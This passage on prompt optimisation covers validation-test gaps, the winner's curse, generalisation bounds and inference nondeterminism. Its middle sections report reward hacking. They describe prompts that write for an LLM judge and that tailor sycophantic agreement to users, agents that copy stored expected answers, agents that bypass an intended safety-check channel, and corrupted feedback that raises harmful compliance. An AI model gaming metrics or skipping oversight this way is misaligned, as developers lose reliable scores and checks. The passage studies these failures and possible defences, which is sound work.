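Hu and Tang ran GEPA and MIPROv2 and used 600 held-out examples to compare reported gains with real ones. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions by type), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) and GSM8K. Each task used a single prompt, so the results concern selection and not credit assignment. The table shows GEPA's average gains over five seeds with 16 validation examples and a budget of 1,000 metric calls.

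| Task | Gain on validation examples | Gain on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation examples, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a worse prompt. With a larger budget of 2,250 metric calls, GEPA gained 18.5 held-out points on TREC with 16 validation examples, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. Scoring a candidate on 16 examples takes fewer metric calls, so GEPA could build a pool of 91 programs, compared with 9 when it used 256. Searching more candidates seems to have made up for choosing among them less accurately.

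MIPROv2 had no such compensation, because it ran 24 trials over much the same instructions in both cases. It gained 11.4 held-out points on TREC with 256 examples and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 examples, its validation scores implied a 5-point gain, but the programs it returned were 1.6 points worse than the one it started from.

The overstatement matters most when the starting prompt is already good, because the real gains are then small but chance inflates the measured gains as much as before. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best program with 16 validation examples, the reported gains were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A developer who re-optimises a working pipeline after a model update is in a similar position.

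In simpler experiments, Hu and Tang had a model repeatedly rewrite one instruction and varied the rule for accepting a rewrite. Over whole runs, no rule that required stronger evidence did better than accepting any rewrite that scored higher. On TREC, requiring a conventional significance test lowered the final gain by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 fresh examples was more useful. It removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

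Two smaller studies found similar problems with small validation sets. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, ran their own optimiser for at most three rounds on validation sets of 14 to 32 examples. Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation sets and 5.2 on the test sets. Validation accuracy improved in 12 of those runs, but test accuracy fell in three of them. Each result comes from one seed. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts for a multi-agent fact-checking system each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, their accuracy differed by 8.34 points, or ten answers.

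### An optimiser that only samples and selects

If picking the best of many prompts can produce much of a reported gain, an optimiser's other machinery may add less than it seems to. Chen tested this by stripping the process down to sampling and selection. The method, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search, repeats four steps:

1. It picks a few training examples at random.
2. It gives them to a model, which writes a new set of prompts.
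3. It scores those prompts on a fixed set of validation examples.
4. It keeps them if they beat the best set so far.

The procedure is close to APE, the early single-prompt optimiser, and doesn't read traces, revise earlier prompts, merge candidates or try to identify which module failed. Chen ran it on the six tasks from the original GEPA experiments and repeated GEPA's runs for comparison. These are the test scores and rollout budgets with GPT-4.1 Mini.

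| Task | Original prompts | Sampling only | GEPA | Rollouts, sampling | Rollouts, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 36.10 | 59.00 | 65.00 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 51.53 | 49.83 | 620 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 54.67 | 49.67 | 7,068 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 94.09 | 90.10 | 920 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 320 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 59.52 | 64.21 | 620 | 1,839 |
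| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 1,761 | 3,936 |

Sampling matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer rollouts and cost $7.70 on average, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. MIPROv2, with the same budget as GEPA, averaged 56.85. On Qwen3 8B, sampling averaged 62.05 and GEPA 62.46.

GEPA and sampling tie on GPT-4.1 Mini because their leads on different benchmarks cancel out. GEPA led by 6.00 points on HotPotQA and 4.69 on LiveBench-Math, while sampling led on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench. Chen then ran sampling with 6,120 rollouts on HotPotQA. This reduced GEPA's lead to 1.33 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, but on Qwen3 8B sampling fell from 61.33 to 60.33, compared with 63.33 for GEPA. GEPA's use of traces may help when a chain of searches goes wrong partway through, but we can't confirm this from the comparison because GEPA differs from sampling in several other ways.

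The budgets were also unequal, and the tie depends on the one used for sampling on HoVer. A first run there used 620 rollouts and scored 45.67. Chen judged this budget too small and reported a run of 7,068 rollouts instead. With the first run, sampling would have averaged 59.6, which is 1.5 points behind GEPA but still a good result for 83% fewer rollouts. The main comparison uses single seeds, so differences of a few points on one task could easily reverse. The comparison still shows that an optimiser's improvement over the original prompts is weak evidence for its search method, since sampling improved them by the same 11 points on average.

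GEPA's loss on PUPA may have come from overfitting to particular examples. Its prompts ran to 6,074 characters and included special cases drawn from individual traces. According to Chen, these special cases didn't transfer to the test requests, which were a mix of non-programming tasks. The sampled prompts totalled 1,459 characters, and the one for removing private details stated a single general rule. This explanation comes from comparing the two sets of prompts. A more direct test would be to delete the special cases from GEPA's prompt and score it again.

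### What a validation-test gap measures

Chen also reports validation and test scores for some of the prompts that sampling selected.

| Task and model | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 96.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |
| IFBench, Qwen3 8B | 88.3 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| AIME-2025, GPT-4.1 Mini | 80.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| AIME-2025, Qwen3 8B | 66.7 | 55.3 | 11.4 |

Chen describes the large gaps as a winner's curse that is worst when the validation set is small and scores on it approach 100%. On IFBench, selection can't be the main cause. The budget of 620 rollouts corresponds to 20 candidates and 30 validation examples, the same numbers as in the worked example. If all 20 candidates had a true accuracy of 51.5%, the best would score about 69% on the validation set, which leaves about 28 points of the gap on GPT-4.1 Mini unexplained. Most of the gap probably comes from the unfamiliar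 constraints in IFBench's test set, which make it harder than the validation set.

Choosing the best-scoring prompt could explain much more of the AIME gap on GPT-4.1 Mini. If 20 candidates each had a true accuracy of 48%, the best would score about 72% on 15 validation problems. The observed score was 80%, which is only about one more correct answer. The two AIME runs had the same budget, so the size of the validation set can't explain why one gap was 32 points and the other 11.

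The choice of examples for a small validation set also matters. Chen had 45 validation problems for AIME. On Qwen3 8B, using the first 15 gave a validation score of 73.3 and a test score of 46.0. A random 15 gave 66.7 and 55.3, and all 45 gave 55.6 and 53.3. The validation score was closest to the test score with the full set, although the full set didn't lead to a better prompt than the random 15.

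A developer can separate the effect of choosing the best-scoring prompt from the effect of a harder test set by scoring the original prompts on both the validation and test sets. Suppose the original prompts for a task scored 85% on validation and 48% on the test. The test would be 37 points harder before any optimisation, and only the rest of the gap could come from the optimiser. Hu and Tang make this correction by comparing gains instead of final scores. The gaps in Chen's table don't include this correction.

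When Chen tripled the budget on LiveBench-Math from 620 to 1,860 rollouts, validation accuracy rose, test accuracy fell, and the gaps between them reached 20.95 and 13.50 points in single-seed runs. The winner's curse alone wouldn't predict the fall in test accuracy, because drawing more candidates of the same kind raises the winner's validation score but shouldn't lower its true accuracy on average. Either the longer runs were unlucky, or some candidates suited the validation problems in ways that lowered their test accuracy.

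On HoVer, by contrast, the gap was much smaller than the formula predicts. The 7,068-rollout runs tested well over 100 candidates on at most 50 validation examples. If chance had affected each candidate's score independently, the gap would have been more than 15 points, but the actual gaps were 3.3 points or less. Chance may have affected most candidates' scores in similar ways, or the validation examples may have been harder than the test examples. The formula is therefore a useful warning about small validation sets, but it predicts the gap in a particular run poorly.

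### A memorised answer key that earned little

Memorisation may also cause a gap, because GEPA's reflection step can copy training answers into a prompt, which doesn't help with new questions. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their pipeline has an orchestrator, which plans the research and writes the report, and a researcher, which searches a fixed collection of news articles. GEPA tuned both prompts. The pipeline ran on GPT-5.4, a newer model than most such studies use. The metric scored each report from 0 to 1, mainly on whether the cited pages supported its claims, and gave a wrong answer zero.

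They divided the data by topic, with 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing. Questions from the same source article all went into the same set, so an answer copied from a training question couldn't help on the validation or test questions. They repeated the optimisation with three seeds.

| Seed | Gain on validation | Gain on test | Gap between gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
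| 1 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The pipeline improved on new topics every time, and each test gain was statistically significant. The gap varied by a factor of almost five.

GEPA memorised training examples. In the winning prompts from the first run, lists of training questions with their answers and sources made up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's. These lists don't explain the 0.123 gap. They cover training topics, none of which appear in the validation set, so they couldn't have inflated the validation score.

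Lumer and colleagues also tested whether the answer key helped on the questions it came from. On the 24 training questions, the optimised prompts scored 0.090 higher than the original ones, close to the gain on new topics. This test is weak on its own because, if scores varied as much as they did on the main test, the true gain could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.22. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics in the key and 0.154 for the others, so the key brought no visible advantage. Some of its entries didn't match the dataset's own answers.

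The gap more likely comes from selecting on few examples with a noisy judge. In the first run, GEPA chose among seven candidates using 24 tasks. If the candidates were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the winner's score would be about 0.08 too high by the formula. The three gaps average 0.106.

A gap therefore does not measure memorisation, even when the prompt contains memorised text. Memorisation can also occur without a gap, because copied answers can raise both the validation and test scores if the test set shares topics with the training set. Splitting the data by topic guards against this. It matters most in narrow fields, where the same names and facts recur and a copied answer is more likely to be useful until it goes out of date.

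The kind of feedback affected transfer more clearly than memorisation did. In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues gave GEPA either separate comments on each aspect of citation quality or one overall number. With separate comments, the average gain on 120 held-out tasks was 0.075. With a single number, the validation score rose by 0.040 but the held-out score fell by 0.021. Each version ran on only two seeds.

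### What generalisation bounds promise

A *generalisation bound* is a mathematical limit on how much worse a prompt can do on new examples than on the ones used to choose it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, study bounds of a type called PAC-Bayes. For a single prompt $p$, a simple version has the form

$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)} + \ln\frac{m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

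Here $R(p)$ is the true error rate, $\hat{R}(p)$ is the error rate on the $m$ examples used for optimisation, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. $P(p)$ is the probability a language model assigns to the prompt's text. The choice of this model, and of any text placed before the prompt, can't depend on the $m$ examples.

The last term, a penalty for searching, shrinks with more examples and grows when the prompt is improbable. The bound covers every possible prompt at once, so it applies to the selected prompt however many candidates the optimiser tried. To do this, it divides the allowed chance of failure $\delta$ unevenly among all prompts, giving natural-sounding ones a larger share. A search that stays among natural prompts has fewer ways to fit the examples by accident.

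Madras and colleagues tried this on hate speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 150 to 300 examples. Their optimiser minimised a related bound instead of the training error, and found the prompt "Is this hate speech?" The bound guaranteed, with 90% confidence, that the prompt's true error was at most 46.8%, and the prompt's test error was 11.2%.

Optimising only for accuracy produced a longer prompt that listed protected characteristics. Its training error was lower (8.7% compared with 13.1%), but its test error was higher, at 14.1%. Its bound was 163%, which guarantees nothing. The order of the test errors fits the theory, though their confidence intervals overlap.

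A held-out test set gives a much stronger guarantee than a bound does. If a prompt made errors on 11.2% of 160 fresh examples, a standard calculation would put its true error below 20% with 90% confidence. Bounds are even less practical for pipelines optimised with GEPA, because their penalty grows with the length of the text and adds up over the modules. They are mainly useful at present for explaining why a few hundred examples can be enough to choose a short, plain prompt. Both bounds and test scores apply only to new examples from the same source as the old ones.

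### Fewer, more informative examples

The worked example and the bounds are both reasons to use more data, but Gao and colleagues found that more examples can also make the search harder. Suppose prompt A solves one question 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. Each question alone separates the prompts clearly, but both prompts average 60% over the two questions. Across a varied set of examples, many such differences cancel out, and those that remain can be smaller than the noise in the scores.

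Their method, p1, runs a set of prompts many times on every question, separates differences in prompt quality from noise in the answers, and keeps the small group of questions, two by default, on which prompt quality differs most. Reinforcement learning then trains a second model to write prompts that do well on those questions.

Gao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on single prompts for competition mathematics. With the original prompt, the model solved 47.0% of the AIME 2025 problems. Training the prompt on all 30 problems from 2024 gave 47.2%, and GEPA gave 46.9%. Training it on two selected problems gave 54.0%, and the resulting prompt also improved results on three other competitions.

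That pair gave the best result of the five small sets they tried with this model, so some of the 7-point gain may come from selection. A second pair gained 3.1 points. Training on one problem did worse, scoring 47.8% and 45.0%, because the prompts fitted little beyond that problem. The best pair also didn't help GEPA as either training or validation data.

On IFBench, using fewer examples led to lower test scores. Good prompts for this benchmark tend to help with most requests, so extra examples don't hide the differences between prompts. Training on all 64 examples raised the test score from 35.0% to 39.5%, compared with 37.4% for 16 selected examples and 35.4% for one. The gain on the training examples rose as the set shrank, from 15 points with the full set to 38 with a single example. A small selected set can guide the search on a varied task, but its scores predict accuracy on new data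 very poorly.

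## When the metric rewards the wrong behaviour

A held-out test set shows whether a score carries over to new examples, but not whether the score measures the right thing, because developers usually apply the same metric to the validation and test sets. If a judge favours long or confident answers, a prompt that makes the pipeline sound confident will score well on both sets, and the developer will see no gap between them. This is *reward hacking*, in which the score rises because of a flaw in the metric while the quality of the work stays the same or gets worse.

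### How a prompt exploits a metric

Reward hacking can happen without any change to a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training a model's weights, picking the best of several outputs and rewriting prompts, and describes the same mechanism in all three. The optimiser keeps whatever scores highest, and some of the highest scores come from outputs that the metric misjudges, so the optimiser can exploit a flaw in the metric without recognising it.

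Let $R$ be the value the designers would give an output if they could check everything they care about. The metric $\mu$ overstates a set of prompts $\Pi$ by

$$g(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi),m)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\Phi(x;\Pi))\big].$$

If $g$ is the same for every candidate, the ranking stays correct. But if $g$ is larger for some candidates than for others, the optimiser may pick a candidate because its score is overstated more. Unlike the winner's curse, this overstatement doesn't shrink as the developer adds examples.

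Researchers first described this kind of exploitation within single sessions. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of learning from rewards, cites 2024 work by Pan and colleagues on *in-context reward hacking*, which arises when the same model repeatedly revises an output and grades it. Prompt optimisation makes the result permanent. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction saved in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation from one such loop may spoil one answer. Later studies have examined saved prompts directly, in production systems and in experiments with deliberately flawed metrics.

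### An illustration with invented citations

An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen in the two-module pipeline. A judge gives each answer half a point for being correct and half for citing a source, but doesn't check that the source exists. On 100 questions, the original prompts produce 60 correct answers and 42 citations, two of them invented.

GEPA's reflection step reads the judge's comment that many answers cite nothing, and adds "Always cite a source" to module 2's prompt. Module 2 now includes a citation in every answer. But module 1's searches find a usable passage for only 55 of the 100 questions, so the model invents the other 45 citations.

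| | Original prompts | With "Always cite a source" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Genuine citations | 40 | 55 |
| Invented citations | 2 | 45 |
| Judge's score | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Score if an invented citation earns nothing | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Score if an invented citation loses half a point | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The instruction helped somewhat, since 15 more answers now cite a genuine source. Whether the pipeline improved depends on how much harm an invented citation does, which the judge's marking scheme did not account for. Better search queries would have raised the number of genuine citations, but with one sentence in module 2's prompt, the pipeline gets full marks for citing without searching any better.

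MIPRO could reach the same result through its demonstrations, because a trace with an invented citation scores well enough for bootstrapping to keep it.

### Writing for the judge

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a case from several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review, compliance and code assessment. An LLM judge compared an agent's explanation of each contract fault with a human reviewer's, and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that it opened every explanation with a fixed passage containing those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faults didn't change.

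The size of that jump is uncertain. The compliance suites, which scored explanations in this way, had at most 19 cases each. No total of 19 or fewer cases could produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different cases. Wahi also gives no figures for precision. The example is good evidence that an optimiser can find a judge's preferences without being told them, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

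The judge of code quality had a more general bias towards tidy-looking work. It gave one service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because the service never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. It also praised a library's error handling as defensive when the code was silently discarding every error. Random mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out over many examples, but if a judge consistently rewards neat naming and descriptive comments, the optimiser can raise scores by selecting prompts that produce them.

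Rewriting the judge's instructions did not remove the problem. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the scores for known faults and added verification steps. The judge's exact agreement with the reference scores started at 46.3% and ended at 42.6%. It rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. But that means it matched the reference on only three more repositories than at the start, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54. The change in order is easy to try, but this experiment doesn't establish how much it helps.

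### Meeting a rule in form only

Replacing the judge with a rule written in code removes the bias towards style, but an optimiser can still exploit the rule's wording. *PrefPO* tested for this on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests with constraints that code can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts. The optimisers rewrote each request separately, and another model then decided whether the new version gamed the criteria.

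| Version of the request | Flagged as gaming the criteria | Passed all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

In one example, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". In other examples, the new prompts banned words that the original request had allowed. The responses pass the check but are narrower than what the user asked for.

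These rates should be read with some caution. The model that flagged the prompts also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised requests, and no human checked the results. The rates also come from a paper that compares its own optimiser with a rival. Some of the edits are arguably sensible, because a model that counts badly needs a margin to reach 50 sentences, but a ban on words the user never mentioned is harder to defend.

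The software that reads the outputs is also part of the metric. Wahi describes an early system in which an optimiser rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the software silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the experts' scores were closer on average to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The system promoted the placeholder prompt as the best candidate, and only a human audit caught the error.

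### Learning the wrong pattern from the examples

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll built three deliberately flawed metrics and ran GEPA on each. In the first task, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the metric rewarded the model for following it. In the second, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the metric rewarded agreement with those who had trusted AI advice before. In the third, the model built chains of linked words and criticised its own work. A grader read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the model's score.

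GEPA found prompts that produced frequent exploitation in all three tasks. Its prompt for the second task instructed the model to debunk the idea for users who checked advice with professionals and confirm it for users who didn't. Nobody had written this policy, but GEPA could infer it from which responses had scored well.

When Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete the exploitative instructions from the prompts, the measured score generally fell and the true score generally rose, though the summary of their work gives no exact rates. This is direct evidence that the instructions caused the exploitation. It also shows that one prompt can contain both useful advice and an exploit, so discarding the whole prompt may lose real gains.

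Ordinary errors in the data can have the same effect as a deliberately flawed metric. In one of Wahi's systems, a bug in the software that imported human reviews marked some contracts as compliant that the reviewer had judged non-compliant. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt.

Copying can inflate scores without any change to the prompt. Some of Wahi's agents found stored results in their workspace that contained the expected answers, and copied them. They scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite, but the same system scored 68.1% without file access. An optimiser can't use such scores to tell a good prompt from a bad one, because both get full marks. The copying was discovered because one of the expected answers was wrong. It required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation, which no genuine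 analysis would do. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases like this, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

### Qualities that nobody scores

An optimiser can also do damage by neglecting qualities that the metric doesn't measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, counts this neglect as a form of reward hacking and notes that it requires no malicious agent. If the metric leaves out cost, for example, the optimiser isn't penalised for writing long prompts. On IFEval-Hard, TextGrad's versions of the requests were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals. In a pipeline, the developer pays for that extra text on every call.

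Safety can change in the same way. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used TextGrad to tune GPT-4.1's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each user's message. They tuned the prompt for 50 steps on harmful requests and measured how often the model complied with other harmful requests. At the start, the model complied with 7% or 8% of them.

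The result depended on which quality the metric scored. With a helpfulness score, compliance with harmful requests never rose above 5% during the run, apparently because the scoring model counted refusals as helpful. When the same model scored correctness, compliance reached 27%. Nobody had tampered with either score. A developer could reasonably have chosen correctness as the more objective measure, without knowing that the helpfulness score discouraged harmful answers.

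These figures are for the worst of the 50 steps, not for the prompt a developer would deploy, and each comes from one run. Training only on harmful requests is also unusual. The experiment shows that a side effect can go in either direction, but the test set contained only harmful requests, so it didn't measure whether the safer prompt also refused more harmless ones.

In a pipeline, the metric may not score how modules reach a result. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used GEPA on teams of agents that could request information through a designated channel. Some of the optimised prompts instead taught the agents to predict the right decision from visible features of the task, and the teams succeeded on new cases without relying on the channel. This isn't necessarily an exploit, because the predictions worked. But if the designers intended the request as a safety check,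 they can't tell from the success rate that the optimised team has stopped using it.

### When someone corrupts the feedback

The flaws in the metric described so far were accidental. Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when an outsider interferes with the optimisation, comparing harmful queries with corrupted feedback. The table shows the largest rise in the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

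| What the optimiser received | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Harmful queries, honest helpfulness scores | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, corrupted scores | +0.48 |
| Harmful queries containing text that imitated feedback | +0.23 |
| The same, with the boundaries of each query marked | +0.07 |

Feedback mattered far more than queries. The optimiser was still instructed to improve helpfulness, but it followed the scores instead. Corrupted scores had almost the same effect on Trace as on TextGrad (+0.45), so the weakness isn't specific to one optimiser.

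The defence in the last row helps the optimiser distinguish text in a user's query from real feedback. It removed about two-thirds of the increase and left the helpfulness score about as high as in the honest run. It can't help when the real scores are corrupt. For that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent metrics and investigating large disagreements, but they didn't test this. Developers who optimise on customer data or use an outside scoring service have the most reason to check where their feedback comes from.

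### Scoring several qualities at once

The obvious remedy for an unscored quality is to score it. Suppose the developer in the citation example subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each invented citation. The original prompts then score $0.51 - 0.02\lambda$ and the new ones $0.80 - 0.45\lambda$. The new prompts still win unless

$$\lambda > \frac{0.80 - 0.51}{0.45 - 0.02} \approx 0.67.$$

A penalty of half a point would only cancel the half point that the judge awards for citing, and the optimiser would keep the instruction. The developer can't easily choose the right penalty in advance because it depends on which candidates the optimiser finds.

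An alternative is to keep a Pareto front over qualities such as accuracy, safety and cost, and have a person choose among the candidates on it. GEPA, as Agrawal and colleagues describe it, builds its front over individual examples instead, so it discards a safer or cheaper candidate that does not get the top score on any example.

Some of the evidence that broader objectives help comes from work on model weights. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on persuasiveness alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. A reward that also depended on how the model persuaded people, combined with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model, improved both persuasiveness and alignment. This combination may not work for prompts.

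All of these methods require the developer to know what to measure. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that existing defences for reward models have the same limitation, because they can correct for a known bias such as length but typically miss biases nobody has identified.

### Hard constraints

With a hard constraint, the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty. The optimiser can reject any candidate that produces invented citations in more than, for example, 2% of answers, whatever its score. DSPy Assertions, an extension of the framework, applied constraints to single outputs. A developer attached a rule to a module, and if an output broke the rule, the pipeline called the module again with the error message added to its prompt.

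In the citation example, code could stop invented titles by checking that each cited title is among the passages the search returned. Module 2 could still cite a real passage that doesn't support the answer, and detecting that takes a judge or a person. Constraints work best for conditions that code can test completely, such as the output format, the prompt length or which tools a module may call.

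Wahi used constraints of this kind to check edits before applying them. The checks limited the number of edits and new examples, searched for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirmed that the output format hadn't changed. No judge could overrule them. Over about 50 iterations, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six of these edits had passed both the mechanical checks and a model's review but lowered the pass rate when the system ran, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the empty marking scheme, which a person found only after the system had promoted it.

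Re-running the system catches edits that lower the score, but not edits that raise the judge's score without improving the output. Limiting the size of edits doesn't solve this either, since a one-line instruction can change a pipeline's behaviour more than a page of advice does.

Adding an instruction not to cheat is a weaker measure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this with five models on three puzzle games that contained deliberate loopholes. Explicitly forbidding exploits lowered the rate of cheating for every model, but not to zero.

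### Judges the optimiser never sees, and human scoring

A developer can also score the original and final prompts with a second judge whose marks never reach the optimiser. If scores rise by 20 points under the first judge but not under the second, the optimiser has probably fitted the prompt to the first judge. The second judge should come from a different model family and use a differently worded marking scheme. Even then, both judges may favour long or polished answers, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the prompt had improved.

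The second judge also loses its independence if the developer uses it repeatedly. A developer who rejects ten candidates because of its scores and keeps the eleventh has begun to optimise against it. Wahi acknowledges this problem in his own system, where a reviewing model could send an edit back with objections up to three times. An edit that passes on the third attempt may satisfy the reviewing model without being any better.

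Reviewers who score a sample of outputs can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. A human expert found that one of Wahi's judges had failed an agent because it reported an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon. Reviewers should see outputs from the old and new prompts in random order, without the judge's marks. They should also check facts, such as whether a cited source exists, because if they read quickly they would favour the same confident, well-formatted answers as the judge.

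The main limit on human scoring is the number of outputs people can read. If reviewers find no invented citations in 60 randomly chosen answers, the true rate could still be as high as almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that upper bound to 1%, they would have to check about 300 answers and find none.

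## How a finished pipeline varies in use

A pipeline's behaviour can still change after its prompts are fixed. Two runs on the same question can give different answers, users phrase questions in ways the examples didn't cover, and the provider eventually withdraws the model.

### Identical requests, different outputs

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The same request often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced most of this variation to the way servers group requests.

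Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can decide which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and all the later text builds on that choice.

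Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software rewritten to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

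Current commercial models vary too. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 deployments, each a model reached through a particular service. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days. Every prompt asked whether a medical device's documents met a requirement, and the model had to return a label, such as "Satisfied", with quoted evidence. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which the five first-day runs did not all agree.

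| Model and service | Label | Passages cited | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these deployments couldn't be run at temperature zero. Eight rejected the setting, and Google's four accepted it but ignored it. Turning down the models' reasoning made label changes more common in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but its labels for one or two prompts changed between the two days, under the same model name. Five runs are too few to establish stability, because a deployment that gave a different answer 10% of the time would often give the same answer in all five.

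Suzuki's company built the self-hosted system in the last row, so an outside replication would be useful. Still, the system allows a clean test of the cause. When eight senders used the server at once, the outputs stayed identical with batch-independent software. Without that software, the full output varied on 58 prompts and the label on five.

A small difference in one call of a pipeline can grow over later calls. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied *prefix caching*, in which a server reuses its earlier computation when a new request opens with the same text as an old one. A module with a long frozen prompt suits caching because its requests all open with that prompt. The experiment ran 80 tool-using tasks of about ten model calls each on small open models, one request at a time and at temperature zero. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. Turning caching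 on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the configuration, and the first difference typically came within the first four calls. On single mathematics questions, caching made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

The tools around the model can also vary. When Suzuki rebuilt a common search index from the same data, 3 of 33 queries returned different results. In the two-module pipeline, such a change would give module 2 different passages even if module 1 wrote the same query.

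Average scores hide most of the variation in a finished pipeline's answers. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a complete pipeline at temperature zero whose totals differed by at most 13 questions out of 1,540, or 0.84 percentage points. This small spread is reassuring for anyone comparing two sets of prompts on a large test, but an individual user can learn much less from it.

### When five steps each work 95% of the time

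If a pipeline has five steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, then all five succeed in

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

of runs. People often quote this calculation as a reason to distrust long pipelines. It assumes that failures are independent and that any failed step ruins the answer, and real pipelines break both assumptions.

If five steps each fail on 5% of questions, and do so independently, about 77% of questions pass through with no failure. The share is higher when the steps tend to fail on the same hard questions. It could reach 95% if the failures all fall on the same questions, or drop to 75% if they never coincide. However, correlated errors make checks less effective. If three independent copies of a step vote on the answer, the majority would be wrong on only 0.7% of questions. If all three misread the same questions, the error rate stays at 5%.

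Later steps can also repair earlier mistakes. Let $P_t$ be the chance that the work is sound after step $t$, $e$ the chance that a step spoils sound work, and $r$ the chance that it repairs faulty work. Then

$$P_t = (1-e)\,P_{t-1} + r\,(1-P_{t-1}).$$

With $e = 0.05$ and no repair, this gives a 77% chance of correct output after five steps. If each step repairs 30% of the faulty work it receives, the chance rises to 87%.

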